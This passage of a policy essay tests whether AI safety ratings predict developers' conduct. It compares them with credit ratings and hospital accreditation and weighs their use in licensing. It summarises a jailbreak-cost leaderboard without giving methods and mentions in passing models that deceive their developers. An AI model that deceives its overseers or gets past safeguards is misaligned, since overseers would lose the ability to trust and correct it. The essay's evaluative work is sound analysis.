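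The text of Anthropic's framework was a better guide than its grades to what happened in February 2026. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, Anthropic could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found that at least six of thirteen companies' frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models.

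The six companies include all four that the institute later criticised for weakening their pause pledges, although in OpenAI's case the reviewers objected partly to the clause about competitors. Williams and colleagues point out that no regulator would let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

### Grok 4 without a system card

A second test is xAI's release of Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025, contrary to its framework. The overall ratings were a fairly good guide here, since the institute had given xAI a D that summer and SaferAI had ranked it last of five companies in June.

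The most relevant criterion was much less helpful. In their later study, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its commitment to publish information about risks, tied for the highest mark among twelve companies. Google DeepMind got 25%. They scored the framework xAI published in August, after the release, so the 75% wasn't a failed forecast. But xAI got the same mark as companies that had kept this kind of promise, even though it had just broken one.

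xAI scored badly overall because its framework was weak in other ways. Its low rank was therefore right about Grok 4 partly by luck, and a company with a better framework could have skipped the system card without any effect on its score.

### Governance grades and current harms

If good governance prevents harm, companies with good governance grades should also do well in the Future of Life Institute's Current Harms domain. In Summer 2026 they mostly did, with a rank correlation, allowing for ties, of 0.83 between the two sets of grades across the nine companies.

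Most of the correlation between governance and current harms grades comes from the top three companies, which did best in both domains. Among the other six, it is only about 0.35. For example, Z.ai got an F for governance and a C- for current harms, while Meta got a D+ and a D-.

Even the correlation of 0.83 is weak evidence that governance prevents harm. The same panel supplied both sets of grades, so the rater effect may explain part of the correlation. Four of the nine Current Harms indicators are benchmarks, and the reviewers described passing these as clearing "basic functionality".

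The harms are also hard to attribute. Anthropic got the best grade in the domain despite reports linking its model to a strike on a school in Minab. The strike, during the US campaign against Iran, reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that a human had made the final decision. Reviewers could reasonably have failed the company if they held it partly responsible, or ignored the link if they thought it was unproven or that the military was responsible.

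### What it costs to defeat a model's safeguards

A better test would use an outcome that someone other than the rater had measured. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, published such a measurement in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models.

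FAR.AI tested all four models under the same conditions with several hundred thousand prompts. It counted a model's safeguards as defeated in a domain, such as biology, if a single reusable attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests. It then estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find such an attack.

| Model | Estimated cost | Institute, Summer 2026 | SaferAI, latest study | AI Lab Watch, misuse prevention |
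|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Over $14,000 | 2.66 | 34% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Over $14,000 | 2.28 | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Under $300 | 2.01 | 20% | 4% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 | 0.65 | 16% | 1% |

FAR.AI found no successful attack on the top two models, so their figures are estimates of the minimum cost of a successful attack. Grok 4.5 was the weakest of the four, and defeating its cyber safeguards cost $24.

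All three ratings in the table fit this order. With only four companies, that could easily be luck, because two of the 24 possible rankings fit, so a random ranking would fit about 8% of the time. But the AI Lab Watch scores date from September 2025, ten months before FAR.AI published its results, so they were a forecast about models that didn't yet exist. AI Lab Watch's overall scores did worse, because they put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. This suggests a narrow score may be a better guide to a specific risk than an overall grade.

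The institute's scores also poorly predicted the size of the gaps between developers' safeguards. Its score for Google DeepMind is much closer to OpenAI's than to xAI's, but Gemini's safeguards were much closer to Grok's than to OpenAI's. SaferAI's scores fit better, with Google DeepMind four points ahead of xAI and thirteen behind OpenAI.

Some evidence also suggests that governance helped produce the strong results. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's policy led it to make its models more resistant to attack than it otherwise would have. Researchers prioritized filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and many teams had to cooperate to deploy them, run them cheaply and decide which customers to exempt. A public commitment made that cooperation easier to get. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and helped run the policy, so he isn't neutral, but the mechanism is plausible. A framework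 isn't enough by itself, since Google DeepMind and xAI also have frameworks without such strong results.

FAR.AI calls its results a floor, not "a clean bill of health". The costs are for an attacker who makes little effort, and an expert would find far more ways past the safeguards. The test also covers only misuse through a model's ordinary interface, so a company could do very well on it while leaving its weights easy to steal or training a model that deceives its developers.

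### Too few companies and too few accidents

Severe accidents are the outcome that matters most, but they are rare and there are only a few frontier AI developers, so nobody can run a strong statistical test of whether grades predict them. Suppose a badly governed company has a 4% chance of a severe accident each year and a well-governed one has a 2% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,140 years of observations from each kind of company. With the nine companies in the institute's index, that would take about 250 years.

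Researchers could instead study more frequent events, such as missing system cards, late safety tests or security flaws. They could also repeat FAR.AI's test on every new model. This would provide much more data, but small failures may have different causes from catastrophes. A company that handles complaints about its chatbot well could still have poor controls on its most capable internal models.

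A rating that prompts a company to improve could also look wrong afterwards. If a company gets an F, fixes its worst problems and then has no accidents, a researcher who compared grades with accidents would conclude that the F predicted nothing.

### Ratings of corporate governance

There are enough ordinary companies to test properly whether ratings predict conduct. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) studied four commercial ratings of American companies as of the end of 2005. Three mainly assessed governance, and the fourth, by a firm called Audit Integrity, mainly assessed the risk of misleading accounts. The study tested whether the ratings predicted restatements (corrections to published accounts), class-action lawsuits and financial performance. Its sample of almost 7,000 companies included 419 restatements and 191 lawsuits.

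The raters barely agreed with one another. Five of the six correlations between pairs of ratings were below 0.08. The ratings by Audit Integrity and GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) modestly predicted restatements. The most prominent rating, by Institutional Shareholder Services, predicted almost nothing, although the firm said it had based its model on more than 4,000 statistical tests.

Even GMI's rating, which seemed the best at predicting restatements, was of little practical use. In a group of 1,489 companies, 108 restated their accounts. A model based on ordinary financial data, such as size and debt, flagged 98 companies, of which 11 restated. With GMI's rating added, the model flagged 240 companies, of which 28 restated. It caught more of the companies that restated mainly because it flagged more companies overall. The share of flagged companies that restated rose only from 11.2%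 to 11.7%.

The published version of *Rating the Ratings* concludes that commercial governance rankings don't give shareholders useful information. Gwynne reports in *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* that Gow advised companies to question whether raising their ratings was worthwhile, and told the raters' clients not to pay for the ratings.

This should lower our confidence in AI ratings, though probably by less than it first seems. American public companies all have to meet the same basic legal requirements, so their governance differs less than that of AI companies, some of which have no safety framework. A crude measure can detect large differences. Commercial raters also looked at arrangements such as takeover defences, which have little to do with whether the accounts are right. Some of the AI criteria, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, are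 much more directly related to the risk.

On the other hand, the commercial raters could test their criteria on thousands of companies and still mostly failed. AI raters chose their criteria and weights by judgment and have almost no data to correct them.

Daines and colleagues also found some support for using narrow scores. The overall rating by The Corporate Library, the fourth rater, didn't predict restatements, but its accounting score did. However, Institutional Shareholder Services' audit score predicted no better than its overall rating.

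Research on environmental ratings suggests that bad marks predict companies' later conduct better than good marks do. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel studied KLD, which listed companies' environmental "concerns" and "strengths" for investors. Companies with more concerns had slightly more pollution and regulatory violations in later years, but strengths predicted neither. If AI ratings work the same way, xAI's F for current harms is better evidence of future conduct than Anthropic's B for governance.

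### Do companies respond to bad grades?

A rating that predicts little could still embarrass companies into improving. The best evidence again comes from KLD. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) predicted that companies with poor ratings would respond most, especially if they could improve at low cost or had more to gain. They studied nearly 600 American companies around the time KLD expanded its coverage, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Social responsibility*. Because KLD chose which companies to add, the study wasn't limited to companies that had wanted a rating.

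Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* reports that companies with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. In later research, Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found that rated companies cut emissions more when their peers were also rated, and that rated peers could affect unrated companies too.

A good rating may lead a company to behave less responsibly. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's ESG ratings from the early 1990s, which found that companies let their performance slip after KLD rated them favourably. A company that already leads its industry may see little reason to do more.

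The institute's scores don't show low-rated AI companies catching up. Between Summer 2025 and Summer 2026, the bottom three companies gained an average of 0.21 points and the top three gained 0.15. xAI, which ranked in the middle, lost 0.58. Changes in the panel and indicators could easily account for the small differences among the other companies, but probably not for all of xAI's fall.

It is also hard to find an AI company's policy that clearly resulted from a rating. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy soon after the Winter 2025 edition, and Meta published a fuller framework. Both are plausible responses to criticism, but California's frontier AI law also protects whistleblowers and requires frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Anthropic doesn't mention ratings in its explanation of Version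 3.0.

G42's framework has the clearest connection to a rater because SaferAI helped write it, but SaferAI did so before grading G42, so the framework was not a response to the grade. The best documented effect of ratings is on disclosure, since companies published new information for Stanford's transparency index in 2024.

### Better conduct or better paperwork

Chatterji and Toffel could look for real improvement because toxic emissions are physical quantities. AI raters mostly see documents, such as statements of policy, so a company can raise its grade by writing better ones.

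SaferAI's weights show how little a developer might have to do to raise its score. OpenAI scores zero on the use of internal auditors for AI risk. If it added a section to its framework that gave auditors this role and earned 75% on that criterion, its overall score would rise by 1.9 points, from about 33% to 35%, and it would overtake Anthropic. The improvement would be real if the auditors then found problems and managers fixed them, but the score would be the same if the auditors only filed an annual form.

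Some harder promises raise a company's score much less. None of the twelve companies promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A company that did would lose control over some embarrassing reports, and its score would barely rise. A company that wanted to move up the rankings with the least disruption would therefore start with auditing.

Developers can game ratings without bad intentions. Karnofsky writes that when a safety requirement seems unreasonable to the staff who must implement it, they may try hard to satisfy its wording but not its purpose. He also worries that Anthropic focused on a few prominent measures to protect its weights and so neglected ordinary security improvements that would have helped against many threats. If he is right, a rater who gave credit for the prominent measures would have reinforced that mistake.

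Raters can make gaming harder by checking things that a company can't change by editing a document. For example, a company can only do better on FAR.AI's test by strengthening its safeguards. It could still tune them to the particular attacks in the test, but FAR.AI kept some of its attacks private, which should help.

### The price of a precise promise

Companies can also respond to ratings by promising less. Karnofsky saw Anthropic's original policy as a first draft and has been frustrated that many people regard any weakening of it as dishonourable. He writes that if he had expected this, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy from the start.

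Suppose, for illustration, that a company gains one point of reputation by making a precise promise and loses three if it later weakens it. The promise is then worth making only if the chance of having to weaken it is below one in three. Because AI changes so fast, a sensible company might put the chance much higher and write something vague instead. If weakening the promise took away only the one point gained, the company would have nothing to lose by making it.

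A company that used discretionary wording from the start would also avoid the kind of downgrade that Stelling and colleagues gave xAI and Google DeepMind, and any embarrassing comparison with an earlier version.

Critics reply that a promise is worthless if a company can drop it without penalty. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argued that people had relied on the policy when making career decisions. Karnofsky suspected this was partly true but had seen few specific examples. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

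The critics are right that some people thought the old policy was firmer than it was, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But the institute hardly penalized the company in its grades, and SaferAI would not have done so under its weights either. Most of the penalty came from public criticism, which raters don't control.

Raters could reduce the problem by initially giving less credit for promises a company can easily withdraw, and more for those that require advance notice or outside approval to change. They could also record whether a company weakened a threshold before or after its models reached it. Anthropic changed its policy before it had declared that any model exceeded the higher thresholds, although its leaders thought a model could well do so within two years. xAI dropped its draft thresholds only after releasing a model that exceeded them.

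## What happened when private ratings were given legal force

AI ratings have no legal force, but American law has given legal force to other private judgments in finance and health care. Credit rating agencies' grades decided which bonds banks could buy, and a hospital can qualify for government payments by passing a private inspection. The credit ratings contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–08, and Congress then ordered regulators to stop relying on them. The hospital system has lasted for more than fifty years, although its private inspectors miss many problems.

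### How credit ratings became rules

A credit rating is a letter grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. AAA is the best, and BBB- or higher is "investment grade". John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909, when investors were free to ignore him. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, by the law professor Frank Partnoy (1999), describes how that changed.

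In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, let them keep a bond on their books at its purchase price if it was rated BBB or better. They had to write off part of the value of any bond rated lower. In 1936 the Comptroller banned banks from buying bonds that the agencies' rating manuals classed as speculative. This ruled out more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds. Bankers objected that ratings reflected only past performance and would give banks a false sense of security. The Comptroller answered that bank directors were still responsible for their investments, but a director who disagreed with a low rating could no longer buy the bond.

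In the mid-1970s the Securities and Exchange Commission began to specify whose ratings counted. A brokerage firm must hold a minimum amount of capital and, when calculating it, deducts a percentage of the value of each bond it owns. Under the new rule this deduction, called a *haircut*, depended on ratings from agencies that the commission recognised. With a 5% haircut, for example, $100 million of bonds would count as $95 million. Later rules limited money market funds to short-term debt with one of the two highest ratings, and let companies register investment-grade debt on a shorter form. The economist Lawrence White (2009) told the Senate that regulation had given ratings "the force of law". By the end of 2000, he added, the commission recognised only three agencies: Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

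### Selling permission instead of information

Partnoy argues that these rules turned a good rating into a *regulatory licence*. Without such rules, an agency sells information and loses customers if the information is bad. Once the law refers to its ratings, the agency also sells permission, which is valuable even if the rating is wrong.

He illustrates this with an imaginary company that grades meat. Shoppers trust its grades only while they are accurate. Then the government bans people from buying meat without a Grade A from an approved grader. The company can now give a Grade A to meat full of fat and filler, because its income depends on keeping the government's approval, not the shoppers' trust.

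Suppose a manufacturer wants to borrow $100 million, and banks can buy its bonds only if they are rated investment grade. If selling to banks would lower its interest rate by one percentage point, the rating is worth $1 million a year to the manufacturer, even if no investor believes it. Suppose also that a careful analysis costs the agency $300,000 and a careless one $50,000. Investors who want information won't pay for a careless analysis, but the manufacturer will. Since borrowers pay the agencies' fees, they also have a reason to choose the most lenient agency.

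Partnoy's main evidence is that ratings became more important in the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s, when regulators were writing them into rules, although he thinks they had become less informative. Even a Moody's executive, Thomas McGuire, complained in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings was causing a "chronic sickness" in the business.

The agencies reply that bonds with low ratings default more often. In one study covering 1900 to 1943, about 10% of the debt in Moody's top category defaulted, compared with over 40% in the category just below investment grade. Partnoy answers that agencies often lower a rating only after the bad news is public. Ratings can therefore rank borrowers roughly correctly without adding anything to what bond prices already show.

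### The failures of 2007 and 2008

Before the crisis, the agencies gave very high ratings to securities built from subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit). Major financial institutions took on large exposures to these securities, which lost much of their value when house prices fell and borrowers defaulted. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) quotes the official inquiry, which called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". The inquiry found that investors often relied on ratings blindly, and sometimes relied on them because the rules required it.

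It is harder to say how much the rules contributed to the failure. Borrowers paid for the ratings, and the agencies used crude models that didn't properly allow for many mortgages failing at once. Either problem could have produced bad ratings even without the rules. But giving the ratings legal force probably made the errors more damaging, because it pushed many institutions to follow the same three agencies, so the same mistake hurt all of them together.

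### What replaced the ratings

Congress responded in 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act. Each federal agency had to find the references to credit ratings in its rules and replace them with its own standard of creditworthiness, as UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains. The new standards mostly make investors responsible for judging creditworthiness.

| Investor | Old test | New test |
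|---|---|---|
| Banks | Ratings from recognised agencies | The bank's own finding that the borrower can pay and is unlikely to default |
| Credit unions | Ratings from recognised agencies | The credit union's own analysis, using evidence such as bond prices and default statistics |
| Money market funds | At least 97% of holdings in the top short-term category | The board's finding that credit risk is minimal, based on the borrower's finances, access to cash, ability to survive shocks and competitive position |

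Banks may still consult ratings, but they must also consider other evidence and make the final decision themselves.

Removing the references took a long time. The commission replaced ratings with credit risk models in Regulation M, which restricts trading during a securities offering, thirteen years after the Act (Lizarraga 2023). In 2017 Partnoy found that some federal loans for highway and water projects still required investment-grade ratings. The Federal Communications Commission had written a new rating requirement only the year before. Section 939A didn't apply to state law, and California's public pension fund had recently increased its reliance on the three big agencies. Partnoy calls this *stickiness*, meaning that people find it hard to stop using a measure once they have organised their work around it.

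The agencies also continued to prosper, and Moody's had an operating margin of 42% in 2015. Research that Partnoy cites found that after the Act the agencies gave more false warnings and their downgrades became less informative. These findings count against the idea that removing ratings from the law would improve them, but so many references to ratings survived that the idea hasn't had a fair test. Investors may keep using ratings not only out of habit but also because ratings are cheap and convenient.

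### How a private inspection can replace a government one

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, pays only hospitals that meet its safety conditions. A hospital can show that it meets them through an inspection by a state agency or through accreditation by an approved private body. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the programme, describes how the private route works:

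1. The accreditor applies for approval, and federal officials check that its standards are at least as strict as Medicare's. They also review its inspection methods, staff and finances.
2. The hospital pays the accreditor a fee. Inspectors visit and examine patient care, records, staff qualifications and the building.
3. If the hospital passes, it gets *deemed status*, which means that the government treats it as meeting Medicare's conditions. This lasts up to three years. The accreditor must refuse a new applicant that has a serious deficiency.
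4. State inspectors re-inspect a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days, without knowing what the accreditor found.
5. If they find a serious deficiency, the hospital loses its deemed status and comes under state supervision. If it doesn't fix the problem in time, Medicare stops paying it.

About 82% of the hospitals in Medicare had deemed status in 2021. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, covered about five-sixths of them.

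The re-inspections have often found serious deficiencies that accreditors missed. In fiscal year 2019, state inspectors visited 99 general hospitals and found serious deficiencies at 48. The accreditor had missed at least one at 42 of those 48. CMS reports a "disparity rate" of 42% because it divides by all 99 hospitals, but the rate is 88% among the hospitals where inspectors found serious deficiencies.

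This is a harsh measure, because an accreditor that catches four of five serious deficiencies still counts as having missed one. Some problems may also have appeared after the accreditor left. Many involved buildings, such as fire safety, but at hospitals with Joint Commission accreditation the disparity rate was higher for health and safety (31%) than for the physical environment (23%).

### Do patients do better?

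Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had only state inspections. They studied 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over who had one of 15 common medical conditions or six surgical ones, and adjusted for differences in the patients' risks. Healthcare Dive and the journalist Carolyn Crist reported the main results:

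| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

Patients reported slightly better experiences at the state-inspected hospitals, and hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other organizations. One of the researchers, Ashish Jha, told Crist that accreditation "doesn't seem to do much in terms of improving outcomes".

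Both groups of hospitals were inspected, so the study compared two kinds of inspector and does not show whether inspection itself helps patients. For a government deciding whether to accept private inspectors, the result is fairly reassuring, because patients did about as well under either kind. But it is weak evidence about the effects of accreditation, because hospitals choose their inspector, and those that choose accreditation may differ in other ways.

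Pellegrini (2019) objected, in a column for the American College of Surgeons, that the study used the wrong measures. He counted 170 published articles that statistically analysed accreditation or certification, and 79% favoured it. Such a count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and researchers may be less likely to publish when they find no effect. A later review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, covered 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five found no effect, and none found overall harm, but the results for death rates conflicted.

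There is better evidence that inspections themselves change behaviour. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during weeks of unannounced Joint Commission inspections with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. In inspection weeks 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 inspection-week patients, though the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. The improvement was greatest at major teaching hospitals, and it disappeared when the inspectors left.

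The same effect could weaken the government's newest check on accreditors. Under a rule that takes effect in June 2027, state officials will gradually stop re-inspecting hospitals and will instead accompany the accreditors' inspectors, according to the American Hospital Association. This means less work for hospitals, but the inspectors will know when they are being watched.

The rule also addresses conflicts of interest. CMS (2026) was concerned that accreditors sold advice to hospitals, often just before inspecting them, and that some gave advance notice of their visits. CMS (2026) no longer allows accreditors to run practice inspections for a hospital before its first real inspection or in the 12 months before its next one.

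### How AI ratings compare

| | Credit ratings before 2010 | Hospital accreditation | AI ratings today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the rater? | The borrower | The hospital | Not the developer |
| Who sets the criteria? | The agency | The government sets the minimum | The rater |
| Can the rater inspect? | It relied largely on what borrowers provided | Yes, on site | No |
| Does the government re-check? | Not individual ratings | Yes, a sample | No |
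| Is there a public alternative? | No | Yes, state inspection | No |

The rated party paid for both credit ratings and accreditation, so payment alone can't explain why only credit ratings ended in disaster. AI ratings currently look better in terms of who pays, since the Future of Life Institute takes no money from big technology companies. But this might change if companies needed a passing grade to operate. They would then pay for advice on how to pass, as hospitals have done. SaferAI has already graded a framework it helped to write.

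The difference in who sets the criteria seems more important. Public officials write the minimum conditions for hospitals, and accreditors mainly check whether each hospital meets them. Credit agencies decided both what counted as a safe bond and which bonds were safe, and AI raters also both set the criteria and apply them. If a law adopted the institute's grades as they stand, a developer's legal position could depend partly on whether it had endorsed the institute's statement on superintelligence.

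AI raters also have less access than accreditors, who can walk through a hospital and read its patient records. AI ratings are much closer to a review of a hospital's brochures and published policies.

A disparity rate of 42% is poor, but the government knows about it and can respond. Nobody had comparable figures for mortgage ratings before borrowers began to default. The lack of re-checks for AI ratings does little harm while the ratings have no legal force, but it would matter a great deal if they did.

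A public alternative also helps. A hospital that dislikes the private accreditors can use a state inspector, which limits the accreditors' power over it. It also means the government keeps its own inspectors, who can check the accreditors' work. Where there is no public alternative, the government can at least let more raters compete. Partnoy notes that the US workplace safety agency once named only two laboratories to certify certain equipment, but later opened the business to others and had recognised ten by July 1993.

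The comparison with AI fails most clearly on outcomes. Researchers can count deaths among millions of patients and defaults among thousands of bonds, but they can't count AI catastrophes in the same way, so serious errors in AI ratings could go unnoticed for much longer. A second inspector using an agreed standard could still find some of them without waiting for an accident.

Financial regulators also had an alternative when they gave up ratings. Partnoy recommended using credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for lending to a riskier borrower, which change as investors get new information. There is no comparable market price for the risk that a developer's model will cause a catastrophe. A regulator that came to rely on AI ratings and then lost confidence in them would have to build its own capacity to judge developers, probably while the companies it had approved were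 still operating. An expiry date in the law would at least make the regulator review regularly whether the ratings still deserved legal force.

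## Whether a licensing authority could rely on these scores

A public authority that licensed AI developers would have to decide whether each applicant was competent, honest and well enough governed to hold a licence. Financial regulators routinely make such *fitness decisions*, and British law is a useful model.

### How Britain decides whether a financial firm is fit

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives firms permission to carry on regulated financial business in the UK. A firm must be "a fit and proper person", and the FCA's *COND 2.5 Suitability* lists what the regulator considers. The FCA looks at all the circumstances, including several that have obvious counterparts in AI, and sets no pass mark.

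| What the FCA considers | Counterpart for an AI developer | What the ratings offer |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' skills, experience and probity | Do its leaders tell the truth about tests and accidents? | Comparisons of public statements with known conduct |
| Sound and prudent management | Can anyone stop an unsafe release? | Grades based mostly on published documents |
| Compliance with the regulator's requirements | Has it followed the rules and answered official questions? | Very little |
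| Connections with other people | Can owners or investors overrule the safety staff? | Descriptions of legal structure |
| Nature and complexity of the business | How dangerous are its models, including unreleased ones? | The company's own test results |

The ratings are least useful for judging probity, which may matter most because an authority has to take much of what a developer says on trust. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. This mismatch is a reason to question the leaders under oath, but it isn't enough to show that they were dishonest.

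The procedure for cancelling a firm's permission matters as much as the criteria. A regulator that proposes to cancel must first send the firm a warning notice. *Part XXVI Notices* (2015), from the Financial Services and Markets Act, requires this notice to be in writing, give reasons and state whether the firm has a right to see the regulator's evidence. The firm can respond before the regulator decides. According to the official notes on *Part XXVI*, the regulator must also follow published procedures. A firm that loses can take the case to an independent tribunal, and older rules in the PRA Rulebook preserve that right if the regulator replaces its decision with a new one.

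A fair fitness decision on an AI developer would need the same five things: published criteria, evidence that the applicant can contest, reasons, an appeal, and an authority that makes the decision itself. SaferAI publishes its criteria and its reasons for each mark. The institute publishes its criteria and a summary of its reviewers' reasons, but a company can't find out which reviewer gave it a low governance grade or why. Neither organization offers an appeal, and neither needs to while its grades have no legal force.

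### Proposals to license developers

OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, though American politics has since turned against regulation. The campaign group ControlAI proposes three tiers of licence. Developers would need the first, a training licence, to train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in recent American state laws. Only those that met the regulator's safety requirements could go ahead.

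Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Their argument doesn't depend on licensing, but it is compatible with a licensing system based on a developer's fitness. Regulating developers would also make information about whole companies more useful.

Notices and appeals take time, and some supporters of licensing want to exempt regulators from ordinary administrative procedure so that they can keep up with the technology. The delay is a serious problem for approving models, since a developer may release several in a year. It is less serious for approving companies, because boards, audit arrangements and managers' honesty usually change more slowly than models. An authority could therefore take the time to hear both sides.

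### A cut-off score

The simplest way to use a rating would be to refuse a licence to any developer below a minimum score. Applicants would know the standard in advance, officials would have little room for favouritism, and a small agency could run the system cheaply. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Developers with higher scores are safer.
2. The scores are precise enough to separate developers on either side of the line.
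3. The authority can put the line in the right place.

The previous tests of predictive validity showed little evidence for the first premise. Even if it is true, the published scores cast doubt on the other two.

The table applies two hypothetical minimum scores, 2.0 (a C) on the institute's scale and 25% on SaferAI's, to five American developers in each set of scores since June 2025.

| Developer | Institute, July 2025 | Institute, December 2025 | Institute, July 2026 | SaferAI, June 2025 | SaferAI, March 2026 |
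|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Licensed (2.64) | Licensed (2.67) | Licensed (2.66) | Licensed (36%) | Licensed (34%) |
| OpenAI | Licensed (2.10) | Licensed (2.31) | Licensed (2.28) | Licensed (34%) | Licensed (33%) |
| Google DeepMind | Refused (1.76) | Licensed (2.08) | Licensed (2.01) | Refused (22%) | Refused (20%) |
| Meta | Refused (1.06) | Refused (1.10) | Refused (1.32) | Licensed (26%) | Refused (21%) |
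| xAI | Refused (1.23) | Refused (1.17) | Refused (0.65) | Refused (19%) | Refused (16%) |

Anthropic and OpenAI would pass every time. Google DeepMind would now have a licence under the institute's scores but not under SaferAI's. Meta would have gained a licence under SaferAI's June 2025 scores and then lost it, at least partly because SaferAI marked it more strictly.

Google DeepMind passes the institute's latest test by 0.01. If three reviewers graded each domain, one of them could have made it fail by lowering one grade from a C to a C-. That would lower the domain score by 0.1 and the overall score by about 0.017, to 1.99.

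The institute doesn't publish its margin of error, but we can illustrate the effect of one with an invented figure. Suppose that scores from equally qualified panels vary around a company's true score with a standard deviation of 0.1. Knowing only the published scores, we should expect a second panel to pass OpenAI about 98% of the time and Google DeepMind about 53% of the time, so whether Google DeepMind got a licence would depend largely on chance.

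Using the letter grades would be worse. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another, so if developers needed at least a C+ to train models, it would be unclear whether OpenAI qualified.

G42 scored 24%, one point below SaferAI's threshold. The study reports G42's mark for internal audit inconsistently, and the discrepancy is large enough to change the total by about a point. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework, so if G42 had passed, its rivals could have complained of a conflict of interest.

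Raising the minimum SaferAI score to 50% would remove these close calls, but only because the authority would refuse every company. Even a company at SaferAI's published peer ceiling would pass by only one point. Someone who believes that no company is fit to develop frontier AI might welcome this, but an authority that believes so should explain why rather than rely on a scale that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational.

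The scores can also be out of date. SaferAI's March 2026 study scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company had replaced in February. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which the study didn't score because the older policy was more comprehensive. An authority could therefore license the company based on promises that no longer applied.

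The ratings also leave out some developers. The institute doesn't rate G42, Microsoft or Amazon, and SaferAI doesn't rate Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A new company would probably have no score from the institute when it applied for a licence, because the institute mainly chooses companies that have already released highly capable models, and the company would need the licence before it could train one.

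The comparison with driving tests only partly supports a cut-off. Supporters can point out that every cut-off is arbitrary, and that we keep driving tests even though they fail people for one mistake too many. But a driver who fails can soon retake the test with a different examiner and is judged on actual driving, whereas a developer that failed a rating would have to wait months for the next edition and would be judged mostly on what it had written.

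### What each mistake would cost

Google DeepMind would fail SaferAI's pass mark and meet the institute's, and the two results can't both be right. If the company is fit to hold a licence, SaferAI's pass mark would stop one of the industry's larger producers of safety research from training new models. Its staff might move to competitors, perhaps less careful ones, and the authority would have fewer companies to compare. If the company is unfit, the institute's pass mark would let it build more dangerous systems with an official licence, which might also make customers and other regulators less watchful.

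Licensing an unfit developer is probably the worse mistake, because a catastrophe could kill a great many people and may be impossible to reverse. A company that loses its licence unfairly can appeal. Let *L* be the harm from licensing an unfit developer and *R* the harm from refusing a fit one. The authority should refuse if the chance that the developer is unfit is greater than

*R* / (*R* + *L*)

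If wrongly licensing a developer is three times as harmful as wrongly refusing one, the authority should refuse when the chance that the developer is unfit is above 25%. If it is twenty times as harmful, the threshold falls to just under 5%.

Neither rating shows how likely a developer is to be unfit. Google DeepMind's score of 2.01 could mean a 2% chance that it is unfit, or a 40% chance. This seems to me the strongest objection to a cut-off, because it would remain even if every panel gave the same scores. The authority cannot work out where to set the cut-off until someone shows how scores relate to failures.

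### One piece of evidence among several

An authority could instead consider the ratings alongside inspection reports, audits and the developer's application, with no automatic consequences for a bad grade. The argument for this is that the raters have gathered relevant facts, which an authority shouldn't ignore just because a nonprofit found them.

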